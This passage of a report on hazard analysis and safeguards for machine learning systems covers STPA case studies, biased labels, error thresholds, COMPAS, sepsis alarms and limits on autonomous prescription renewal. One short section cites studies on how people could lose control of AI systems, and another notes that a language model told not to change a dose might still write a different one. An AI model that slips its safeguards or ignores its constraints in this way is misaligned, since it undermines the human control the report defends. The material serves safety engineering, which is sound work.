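Scenarios can also show that a requirement is too weak. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which a witness wrongly confirms a match and a judge then issues a warrant for a lookalike. The requirement for other evidence would not prevent this if the force counted the witness's confirmation as that evidence. The software chose that person for their resemblance to the offender, so the witness is likely to make the same mistake. The analysts should therefore stop identifications that follow a match from counting as other evidence, and then repeat the steps, because detectives could misapply the new rule too.

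### Evidence from face recognition and opioid scores

In an early demonstration, Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to machine learning systems that can cause social as well as physical harm. They analyzed police face recognition and identified 21 hazardous states and 32 unsafe control actions. The hazardous states included wrongful warrants, investigators who trust the results too much, and searches for an offender who is not in the database.

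All 32 concern decisions by the development team. For example, if developers never define success in terms of social harm, they may overlook small differences in accuracy between demographic groups. The table above covers the police side. A full analysis needs both, because developers and detectives control different safeguards, such as correcting the training data and checking an alibi.

The researchers say their analysis produced the mistaken-warrant scenario "mechanically", but wrongful arrests after face searches were already publicly known by 2023. The study therefore shows that STPA can organise known dangers and connect them to design decisions, which is easier than discovering unknown ones.

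Jatho and colleagues' other case study covered opioid risk scores. According to *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024*, 52 of 54 American prescription monitoring programmes have adopted NarxCare, which produces such scores. The programmes' stated goal was to prevent addiction and overdoses, but Jatho and colleagues concluded that the score targeted drug diversion, the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs.

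These two aims can conflict. A patient whose doctor refuses a prescription may buy drugs illegally, with no doctor or pharmacist to guard against an overdose. Jatho and colleagues point out that diversion and prescribing fell as the programmes spread, while overdose deaths rose. Illicit fentanyl was spreading during the same period, so this pattern doesn't show that the scores caused deaths. Other researchers had already found the mismatch after much work, but the STPA team found it in the first steps, which require analysts to state what the system is for.

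Jatho and colleagues had no access to a real scoring system and relied on manuals, legal documents and published research. Bamboo Health, which makes NarxCare, describes its product differently. It says the overdose risk score flags patterns like those of patients who died of an unintentional overdose, but does not predict whether anyone will overdose. By that account, the score is closer to the programmes' stated goal than the team thought, though it is unclear what a doctor should conclude from a high score.

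Jatho and colleagues also cite tests by A. E. Kilby, who built models from similar data. Among the 1% of patients with the highest scores, only 11% were true positives, and this group included only 37% of the patients the score was meant to find. These figures describe Kilby's models and may not hold for NarxCare.

*Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* describes a 2026 attempt to approximate NarxCare more closely. Researchers followed the product's published documentation and trained models on insurance claims and on California's prescription records. At best, 32% of the patients the models flagged were true positives, compared with a reported benchmark of 75%. Part of the gap may come from the outcomes the researchers chose, since in the California data they had to use treatment for opioid addiction as a stand-in for addiction itself.

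Risk scores can also miss the people they are meant to protect. Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’* reports that an opioid risk score from Epic, a health records software company, flagged only 185 of 2,362 patients who had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder.

Bamboo Health's *Peer reviewed study validates NarxCare as effective patient screening solution* describes a study, funded by the US National Institutes of Health, that found NarxCare effective as an initial screen for opioid risk. Many false alarms can be acceptable in an initial screen if a doctor looks into each one, but they do much more harm if doctors respond by turning patients away.

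Doctors have reasons to turn away patients with high scores. One is the threat to their licences. Another, described by Jatho and colleagues, is that the scores of all of a doctor's patients are combined, so a doctor who accepts several high-scoring patients may look careless even if every prescription is right. The AI Incident Database includes an account of a woman dropped by her medical practice after a high score, although the only other physician she saw was her psychiatrist. A patient interviewed in KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* believes that having had surgeries and seen many doctors counted against her. Such accounts can't show how common refusals are, and patients rarely learn whether a score caused one.

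In the STPA table for the opioid score, a score that is too high can lead doctors to abandon a patient or withhold the best treatment. A missing score is also dangerous because it defaults to zero, which could reassure a doctor treating someone prone to addiction.

### Adding misuse and attackers

Analysts can use the same diagram to look for foreseeable misuse. For example, a disclaimer in Bamboo Health's *Understanding NarxCare* (2023) leaves the decision to the clinician. An analyst would treat this as an instruction that doctors might not follow, and would ask what pushes a busy or frightened doctor to follow the score instead. The answer could lead to a requirement outside the software, such as a rule barring regulators from judging doctors by their patients' scores.

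Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, found that System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis, needed only a few changes for AI. One of their cases was a Dutch system, still in development, that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. A doctor who doesn't understand why the alarm sounded might order the wrong test. Developers can also make dangerous choices, for instance by training the model on clinical data that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. Such a model could look accurate in testing and still give no early warning.

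Rismani and colleagues also noticed that the control diagram changes with hospital policy. The warning is information for doctors to weigh if they may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the software controls them.

Analysts can use STPA-Sec, a version of STPA, to cover deliberate harm. *SAMD* (2026), which applies it to AI medical devices, describes steps close to those of ordinary STPA. The main difference is that analysts also consider how an adversary could cause each hazard. In the police example, they would ask who might want the wrong person arrested and which parts of the system that adversary could reach. A detective might edit a photograph until it produces a match, or an outsider might add mislabelled pictures to the database to frame somebody. The 21 hazards that Jatho and colleagues found include altered photographs, database tampering, framing and unauthorised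 surveillance.

STPA suits this work because it is a worst-case method, as *RL-STPA* (2026) notes. A fault tree needs a probability for each event, but an attacker doesn't strike at random and may wait until a safeguard is down. However, *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that three STPA software tools, A-STPA, XSTAMPP and SafetyHAT, cover device failures but not malicious attacks.

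### Alerts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

Thomas and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied STPA to software that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) already uses to warn clinicians about problems such as dangerous drug combinations. The software follows human-written rules and does not learn from data. The team interviewed experts, drew the control structure and traced unsafe actions by clinicians, the software, the technical staff and the clinical councils that request new rules.

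The losses included a patient's death, staff burnout and unaffordable care. The team named three main hazards: a patient receives substandard care, the software is unusable in clinical practice, and unauthorised people gain access to patient data.

Three or four people manage about 4,000 rules. They usually learn that a rule has broken only when a clinician chooses to report it, and the detailed logs disappear after 30 days. If the servers are overloaded, the software may silently skip an alert, and a doctor who sees no warning may assume there is no danger. Clinicians can also bypass the rules by accident if they type a medicine into a free-text note, because the software may not check it against other prescriptions.

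One problem arose even though the software did what its designers intended. A rule automatically updates the patient weight that doctors use to calculate doses, which helps on hospital wards where staff often forget to enter it. But cancer specialists need that weight to stay fixed during chemotherapy. When staff at a primary care clinic record a new weight, the rule changes the figure in the treatment plan, and the specialists have to review the plan by hand.

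Clinicians override about 90% of alerts, but that figure includes notices whose only button is "OK", so it isn't good evidence that most warnings are useless. Nobody has the job of separating these notices from the warnings clinicians chose to override, so the VA can't tell which warnings doctors are right to ignore.

Thomas and colleagues recommend giving every rule an owner who checks whether it still works and still matches medical guidelines. They also recommend that the VA look for problems before clinicians report them, including through hazard analysis before use. Their other recommendations are to communicate better with the software's supplier, have enough staff, and give accident investigators a way to tell the technical team when a rule contributed to harm.

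This is stronger evidence than the 2023 case studies, because the team could question people who knew the system. But many of the scenarios came from those interviews, so some staff already knew about the problems. The analysis mainly helped by connecting the problems and showing that nobody was responsible for fixing them. The team doesn't claim to have found every unsafe action, and the report doesn't measure how many patients the faults harmed.

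### New applications and help from language models

Researchers have recently applied STPA to a wider range of AI systems. *RL-STPA* adapts it to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, so there are no decision rules written by engineers to inspect. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains how STPA handles human operators, who may receive information late or misunderstand what a machine is doing. Analysts can turn these problems into requirements that engineers can test, such as a time limit or a confirmation step.

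Two other studies, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), examine how people could lose control of AI systems. The 2026 study derives a constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. Checking this constraint requires a reliable way to measure those capabilities.

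Language models can reduce the large amount of skilled work that STPA takes. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends walking trails. They identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and analysing the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. With human supervision, the model merged the hazards into 50, which is still far more than Leveson and Thomas recommend. People had to judge which ones mattered, so much of the skilled work remained.

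*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy when tested on analyses that engineers and researchers had built. That accuracy is useful for routine work, but it is weaker evidence that a model would notice something the engineers had missed.

The number of unsafe control actions listed depends heavily on the choice of model. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had five models analyse the same three systems (an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller). The models' averages ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. A longer list may be more thorough or just more repetitive. All five models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026.

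Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to their own analysis tool. They warn that such tools can cite safety standards that don't exist, write requirements too vague to test and leave no record of how they reached a result. Their tool creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, action and type of error, and the model must fill it in or explain why it doesn't apply. Automatic checks then flag vague words such as "adequate". The tool won't produce a report for distribution until someone corrects the errors or records a reason for overriding them.

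With the written principles that guide the tool, the average safety score on 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. However, the blank entries cover only the controllers and actions that the model listed earlier. If the model leaves the jail out of the police diagram, the analysis will not cover whether the jail held someone too long. A person who knows the system should therefore check the control structure before the model continues the analysis.

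### Limits of the method

An STPA depends heavily on who carries it out, as Jatho and colleagues acknowledge. Their team for the opioid study had five machine learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert, and they say the sociologist improved both studies. Neither team included a doctor, a pharmacist, a police officer or anyone harmed by a score or a match. These people might have known about dangers that don't appear in manuals, such as how detectives talk about a match when they seek a warrant.

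The method also doesn't estimate probabilities. An analyst can use it to show how a wrongful warrant might happen, but not to predict whether there will be one a year or one a week. Engineers need such estimates to compare risks under MIL-STD-882E, or to decide whether the cost of a safeguard is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent.

Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the results by the losses they could lead to. This helps when only a few hazards could lead to the worst losses. But Jatho and colleagues linked 17 of their 21 face recognition hazards to at least five of nine losses, so ranking this way would barely narrow the list. A police force would also need to test how often the software matches the wrong person, and check its records to see how often detectives seek a warrant based on a match alone.

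## Choosing the objective and setting error limits

A machine learning model learns to predict the label, which is the answer its developers mark as correct in the training data. Developers often can't directly measure what they care about, such as how ill a patient is, so they use a stand-in from their existing records. A hazard analysis can reveal a bad stand-in, as it did with opioid risk scores, but some bad stand-ins look so sensible that nobody questions them.

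### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software picks the patients. Such tools score about 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used tools.

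The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients whose risk scores were above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, which raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

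The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year without using race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. The software therefore rated people as healthier if they had received less care. A developer who checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have found nothing wrong.

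The choice of cost had some justification, because the programme was partly meant to save money and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading tools by how well they predicted cost. To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients. The table describes the highest-scoring 3% of patients under each model.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
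|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share of the group but made cost predictions somewhat worse. That share was still far below the 46.5% in the simulation, which relied on patients' actual conditions, and those cannot be known in advance.

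The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The study didn't follow patients to see whether better scores made them healthier.

Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected very little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among people with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health within each score band would have given 26.9%. A team can avoid relying on such corrections by training models on several plausible labels and comparing the people each model selects before choosing a label.

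The same problem affects policing, where software meant to predict crime usually learns from arrests, which also depend on whom the police watch most closely. A targeting model trained on strikes that commanders approved would learn what commanders approve, including their mistakes.

### From the harm of an error to a threshold

Even a model trained to predict the right label only gives a probability, so somebody has to decide how high it must be before the system acts. A false positive is acting on a person who doesn't have the condition, and a false negative is failing to act on one who does. Let C(FP) and C(FN) be the harm from each error, and p the probability that the person has the condition.

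If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × C(FP). If it does nothing, the expected harm is p × C(FN). Acting is better when the expected harm of acting is smaller, which rearranges to:

p > C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN))

If missing an illness is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for follow-up is 1/21, or about 4.8%. A hospital should therefore follow up a patient with a 5% chance of being ill, even though 19 out of 20 such patients will be fine. If wrongly detaining someone is nine times as bad as wrongly releasing them, the threshold for detention is 9/10, so a court should detain only people whose risk is above 90%.

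The formula needs true probabilities, which many products don't supply. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 from a common hospital model does not mean a 60% risk. The formula also assumes that an error harms everyone equally, but jail does more damage to a single parent than to someone with no dependants. And it assumes that the system must decide every case, when it could pass uncertain ones to a person.

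### Who sets the ratio

The ratio can matter more than the quality of the model. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that, for tools predicting reoffending, a miss is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. Those ratios give thresholds of about 28% and 6%. The ratios aren't specific to detention, but a court that adopted either threshold would jail a defendant with a 40% risk, whom the 90% rule would release. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read as a ratio of harms, this gives a threshold of 91%.

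Data can't show which of these ratios is right, because they reflect different views about liberty and safety. For courts and police, the public body that ranks the losses should therefore also set the ratio. In medicine, a patient deciding whether to have a biopsy can apply their own ratio, but a hospital-wide alarm needs one setting for everyone, so clinicians and patients' representatives should agree on it. Armies have less freedom to choose, because Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

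Every threshold implies such a ratio, so declining to choose a ratio because it is partly guesswork doesn't avoid the problem. At a threshold of t, a miss counts as (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. At a supplier's default of 50%, wrongful detention and wrongful release would therefore count as equally bad, even if nobody at the company had thought about it. Buyers can do this calculation for any threshold that applies to a true probability, and ask whether they would defend the resulting ratio in public.

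### Rare conditions and large populations

A threshold applies to each decision separately, but the number of people a system harms also depends on how many it examines and how common the condition is. Jatho and colleagues imagine police using a 99.9% accurate face recognition system on about 5.4 million adults in New York City. It would still misidentify about 5,400 of them.

If only 100 of those adults were wanted, the system would correctly flag nearly all of them, but it would also flag about 5,400 innocent people. Fewer than 2 in every 100 flags would be correct. This share is called the positive predictive value (PPV), and it can be very low even when the headline accuracy is high.

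PPV depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the condition is present. For example, a test might detect 90% of people with a disease and wrongly flag 5% of people without it. If 1 in 1,000 people has the disease, then among 100,000 people the test finds 90 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 who are healthy. The PPV is 90 out of 5,085, or 1.8%. Among 100,000 patients at specialist clinics where 1 in 10 has the disease, the same test finds 9,000 of the 10,000 who are ill and wrongly flags 4,500 who are healthy, so the PPV is 67%.

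An accuracy figure from the clinic is therefore a poor guide to how the test would perform as a screen for the whole population. The organisation deploying a system should set a minimum PPV and a maximum number of people it expects to flag wrongly each year, using the base rate among the people the system will examine. It should also limit misses, because a system that flags almost nobody can easily meet the other two limits.

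### The COMPAS dispute

Limits on errors become harder to set when base rates differ between groups. COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, gives defendants a score from 1 to 10. In 2016 ProPublica checked the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, against whether they reoffended within two years, counting any score above 4 as high risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had a high-risk score. Among those who did, 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had a low-risk score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black people.

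Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. A high-risk score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, so the tool had roughly equal positive predictive values (PPVs). Some critics also thought ProPublica's cut-off score was too low and preferred 7.

Chouldechova analysed 6,150 of the defendants and found that both sides' figures were correct. PPVs were about equal for black and white defendants at cut-offs of 4 or higher, but error rates differed at every cut-off. Error rates differed despite the similar PPVs because 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

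Simple counting shows why. Suppose a share p of a group reoffends and the tool misses a share FNR (the false negative rate) of them. The people it correctly flags then make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. With a PPV of 0.6, every 60 correct flags come with 40 wrong ones, so multiplying by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the wrong flags. The false positive rate, or FPR, compares these only with the people who do not reoffend, who make up 1 − p of the group. Dividing by that share gives:

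FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

A tool might have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. If half of the people in one group reoffend, the tool correctly flags 325 of those 500. It also wrongly flags about 217 of the 500 who don't reoffend, an FPR of 43%. If 30% of the other group reoffend, the tool correctly flags 195 of 300 and wrongly flags 130 of 700, an FPR of 19%. Someone who would not have reoffended is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate, even though 60% of flagged people reoffend in both groups.

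A developer could lower the higher FPR to 19% while keeping the PPV at 0.6, but the tool would then miss 72% of reoffenders in that group and 35% in the other. A tool can have equal PPVs and equal error rates across groups only if the groups have the same base rate or every flag is correct. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) came to the same conclusion.

Which inequality matters more depends on what a flag leads to. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing rule that gives high-risk defendants longer sentences. If a high score adds 12 months, FPRs of 43% and 19% mean that people who would not have reoffended serve about three months longer on average in one group than in the other. Some courts use risk scores to decide who gets extra help, in which case being wrongly flagged may be a benefit. The care management algorithm was also used to offer help, and the main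 injustice was to the sick people it did not flag.

When a flag can lead to jail, the false positive rate deserves more weight than Northpointe gave it, because it measures harm to people who would not have reoffended. But that doesn't make equal false positive rates the right goal, since a court could achieve them by jailing more people from the group with the lower base rate, which would help nobody in the other group. Better predictions, or milder consequences for a high score, would reduce the harm to both groups.

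The base rates are also open to question because they count only crimes that reach official records. If police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, some of the gap between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and equal PPVs would partly reflect policing too.

### Sepsis alarms since 2021

These problems combine in hospital alarms for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in hospital has sepsis, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2018 the health records company Epic released a sepsis prediction model, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted.

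Researchers often judge such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found 0.63. The model raised alarms in 18% of stays, but only 12% of those alarms were right, and it missed 67% of patients with sepsis.

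The label was part of the problem. University of Michigan IHPI explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had set its onset as the time a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to recognise sepsis that doctors had already spotted. It also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, but an alarm adds very little once a doctor has ordered antibiotics.

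In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals train on their own records using a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The study compared the sites at the score threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

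| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Flagged among patients without sepsis | PPV | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 17% | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 12% | 26% | 29 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 6% | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 4% | 20% | 35 |

The new version of the sepsis model beat the original at every site. The original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon because fewer of its patients had sepsis. Cut-offs don't transfer between sites either. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have missed more than 40% of cases.

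The figures overstate the model's performance. It can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a result was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as misses, the model caught only about 42% of cases there.

Doctors at the four sites could also see the alarms, which might have prompted them to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers' definition of sepsis relied on. An alarm could therefore have been counted as correct because of the orders it prompted, although recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived.

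Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the second version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. The AUROC was 0.89 under the definition used in training, and 0.85 and 0.94 under two others in official use. At a cut-off that balanced misses against false alarms, the model detected 82% of cases with a median warning of 3.4 hours, but only 11.4% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That share was 6.8% and 5.9% under the other two definitions. A hospital therefore has to choose its definition of sepsis before it can set a meaningful limit on false alarms.

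Some other sepsis models appear to be better than Epic's second version at telling patients with sepsis from those without it. Wong and colleagues note that reported AUROCs are generally higher for COMPOSER, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System and Sepsis Watch. Dutta and colleagues cite 0.95 for SepsisFinder and 0.90 for DeepAISE in intensive care, but both results come from past records. These comparisons are weak because the studies used different patients, and sepsis was more common in some than in others. Wong and colleagues also say that every sepsis model produces many alarms.

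Neither of the 2026 studies measured whether Epic's new version saves lives. An earlier before-and-after study found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's sepsis model. However, that study identified patients from billing codes, and staff who were looking harder for sepsis may have found more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if no additional patients survived.

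Whether a PPV of 11% is acceptable depends on what the alarm triggers. If missing sepsis is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary bedside check by a nurse, checking is worthwhile for any patient whose risk is above 4.8%. Starting strong antibiotics automatically would need a much higher threshold, because they can harm patients who don't need them. In Dutta and colleagues' test, the PPV did not exceed 50% at any cut-off, so the score alone could not justify a treatment that is as harmful when unnecessary as a missed case.

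## Limiting what the system may do alone

Even a well-chosen threshold lets some wrong decisions through, and the harm they cause depends on what the software can do on its own. Engineers can therefore make a system safer without improving its predictions, by limiting the actions it can take and making sure somebody can stop it.

### Legion's limits in Utah

Utah's agreement with Legion Health lets the company's software renew some psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the software may renew only non-controlled maintenance medicines that a clinician has already prescribed, such as common antidepressants. It can't issue a new prescription, change a dose, or renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines (sedatives such as diazepam) or antipsychotics. Doctronic's list is much broader, with nearly 200 medicines for conditions from asthma to high blood pressure.

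Limits on scope are strong because they don't depend on the software detecting anything about the patient. But they need to be enforced outside the AI model, because a language model with written instructions never to change a dose might still write a different one. If the program that sends the prescription copies the drug and dose from the clinician's original and rejects anything else, the wrong dose won't be sent.

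The agreement also includes hard stops, which end the automatic process at once. Legion's software must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human. Most of these stops work only if the software detects the problem, so it will carry on if a patient hides suicidal thoughts or does not yet know that she is pregnant. Designers should therefore use scope limits wherever they can, and reserve hard stops for dangers that could affect anyone taking an eligible drug.

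Utah also limited the agreement to 12 months and required clinicians to check the early renewals. The state waived some licensing enforcement, but patients who suffer harm keep their legal remedies.

### Slowing, checking and halting

A rate limit caps how many decisions the software can make before somebody checks the results. The number of people a fault reaches is roughly the number of decisions per day, times the share that are wrong, times the days until someone notices. Suppose a faulty update makes 1% of prescription renewals dangerous and a monthly audit finds it after 30 days. The fault reaches 3,000 patients if the software handles 10,000 renewals a day, but only 150 if it is limited to 500 a day.

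Engineers can also limit how often a system produces one type of outcome. For example, a rule that paused ETS's voice recognition software whenever it flagged more than 10% of a week's recordings would have stopped it almost immediately, without anyone having to work out which recordings were fraudulent.

An independent checker is a separate program that can block an action but can't start one. It should be simple enough to test thoroughly, and it should use different information from the main model. For renewals, it might check the request against the pharmacy's record of dangerous drug combinations. A second language model that reads the same patient answers is a weaker check, since a missing fact would cause errors in both.

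When several actions are possible, the system should start with one that somebody can undo. A clinic can supply a week of tablets before it supplies 90 days' worth, and detectives can check where a suspect was before they seek a warrant. Designers can add a delay before an irreversible action. An agency that plans to cut someone's home care could send a notice and wait a month to give the person time to point out an error like the one in Arkansas. A delay helps only if new information can arrive or somebody reviews the case during it.

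Finally, the operator needs a way to halt everything. Switching off the software alone would leave wrong renewals waiting at pharmacies and warrants based on bad matches still active, so the operator also needs a record of every action since the fault began and the authority to cancel those actions. The stop control should run separately from the software it stops. Front-line staff should be able to use it without asking permission, but restarting should need approval from someone senior.

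Organisations should also rehearse halting the system and running the manual service that replaces it. If 5,000 patients rely on a renewal system and the clinic's staff can handle 100 requests a day, processing one request from each patient would take 50 days. Managers who know this will hesitate to halt the system.

### Handing over uncertain cases

A system can also leave a case undecided, which engineers call abstention. Passing that case to a person is called escalation. Suppose a model decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong, an error rate of 5%. The developer then sends people the 200 cases in which the model is least confident. If those 200 contain 35 of the errors, 15 remain among the other 800, an error rate of 1.9%.

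The improvement comes entirely from the model being less confident when it is wrong. The table compares this result with two others.

| How the 200 cases are chosen | Errors among the 200 | Errors left in the 800 | Error rate in the 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 40 | 5.0% |
| Least certain first | 35 | 15 | 1.9% |
| Least certain first, but 30 of the 50 errors come from missing facts | 26 at most | 24 at least | 3.0% at least |

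In the last row, the model cannot detect that a fact is missing, so its confidence does not help identify those 30 errors. About six of them will be among the 200 by chance. Even if the 200 also include all of the other 20 errors, about 24 errors remain outside them.

Systems in all three fields often lack relevant facts, such as that a patient is newly pregnant, that the offender's picture isn't in the collection, or that a building's use has changed since the last satellite image. A system that abstains only when its confidence is low won't catch the resulting errors. It also needs separate rules about its inputs, such as refusing to decide if a required answer is blank or an image is older than a set limit.

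The 1.9% also covers only the cases that the software keeps. If reviewers correct 25 of the 35 errors they receive but wrongly overturn 5 of the 165 correct decisions, 30 errors remain among the full 1,000 cases, or 3%. That is still better than 5%, but worse than the 1.9% a supplier might advertise. Stanford researchers showed in 2020 that abstention can raise a model's average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between groups, so developers should check the remaining errors for each group separately.

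Developers can calculate which cases to refer by extending the threshold formula. Let p be the probability that a medicine has become unsafe for the patient, and let R be the cost of referring the case, including the harm from waiting. The software should approve a renewal on its own only if p × C(FN) is below R, and refuse one on its own only if (1 − p) × C(FP) is below R. It should refer all other cases.

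Suppose approving an unsafe renewal does 20 units of harm, refusing a safe one does 5, and referring a case to a clinician does 0.4. The software may then approve alone when p, the probability that the renewal is unsafe, is below 2%, and refuse alone when p is above 92%. If clinicians fall behind and the longer wait raises the harm from a referral to 1, those limits move to 5% and 80%. An understaffed clinic would then have a reason to let the software decide more cases alone, including riskier ones. A hospital can prevent this by fixing the limits in advance and enrolling fewer patients when the queue grows.

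### Choosing a safe state

The safe state is the condition a system falls back to when it fails or its output is too uncertain. It is easy to identify for many machines, such as a train that can stop or a power saw that can switch off. Doing nothing is more dangerous in medicine and the courts, so designers have to choose a fallback for each decision.

Stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms or a relapse, and a gap in other treatments can be fatal. Kevin Houdeshell, an Ohio man with diabetes, died in January 2014 after he couldn't renew an expired insulin prescription over the New Year holiday. Ohio later changed its law so that pharmacists could dispense more than a three-day emergency supply of such medicines.

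A renewal system could use the same idea. When it can't decide, the patient should receive a short supply at the existing dose, under an order a clinician has written in advance. A clinician should then review the case before the supply runs out. If nearly all reviews finish within three days, a week's supply leaves a reasonable margin.

The exceptions should cover patients for whom another dose may be worse than a missed one. An antidepressant can aggravate mania, so a patient with signs of mania needs a clinician's decision the same day. A suicidal patient also needs urgent help, and both a large supply of tablets and abrupt withdrawal of treatment could be dangerous. Pregnancy calls for a quick review of the particular drug, because some medicines can damage a foetus and stopping others can make the mother seriously ill. Escalation is not a safe state in any of these cases if it waits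 ten days in an inbox.

A court deciding whether to detain someone risks either holding a person who would have caused no harm or releasing one who will. If the software can't produce a reliable score, it should return no score, and the judge should decide as if the tool didn't exist. A zero or a middling number would look like evidence, as happens when missing opioid scores default to zero.

If no judge is available before the legal deadline, the defensible default for most defendants is release with light conditions, such as reminders of court dates. The US Supreme Court said in 1987 that liberty is the norm and detention before trial the exception. Release is also easier to reverse than detention, because a judge can later order the defendant's arrest but can't undo time spent in jail. This argument is weaker for serious violent charges, since a victim's death is also irreversible. Those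 cases should go to an on-call duty judge the same day.

For a planned military strike, the safe state is to hold fire. The commander may lose an opportunity, but can often look again and strike later. A missile defence battery has no such safe state, because holding fire can leave the people it protects to be killed. Armies therefore let these weapons act very quickly, which went wrong for the United States in 2003.

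### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire interceptors automatically. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

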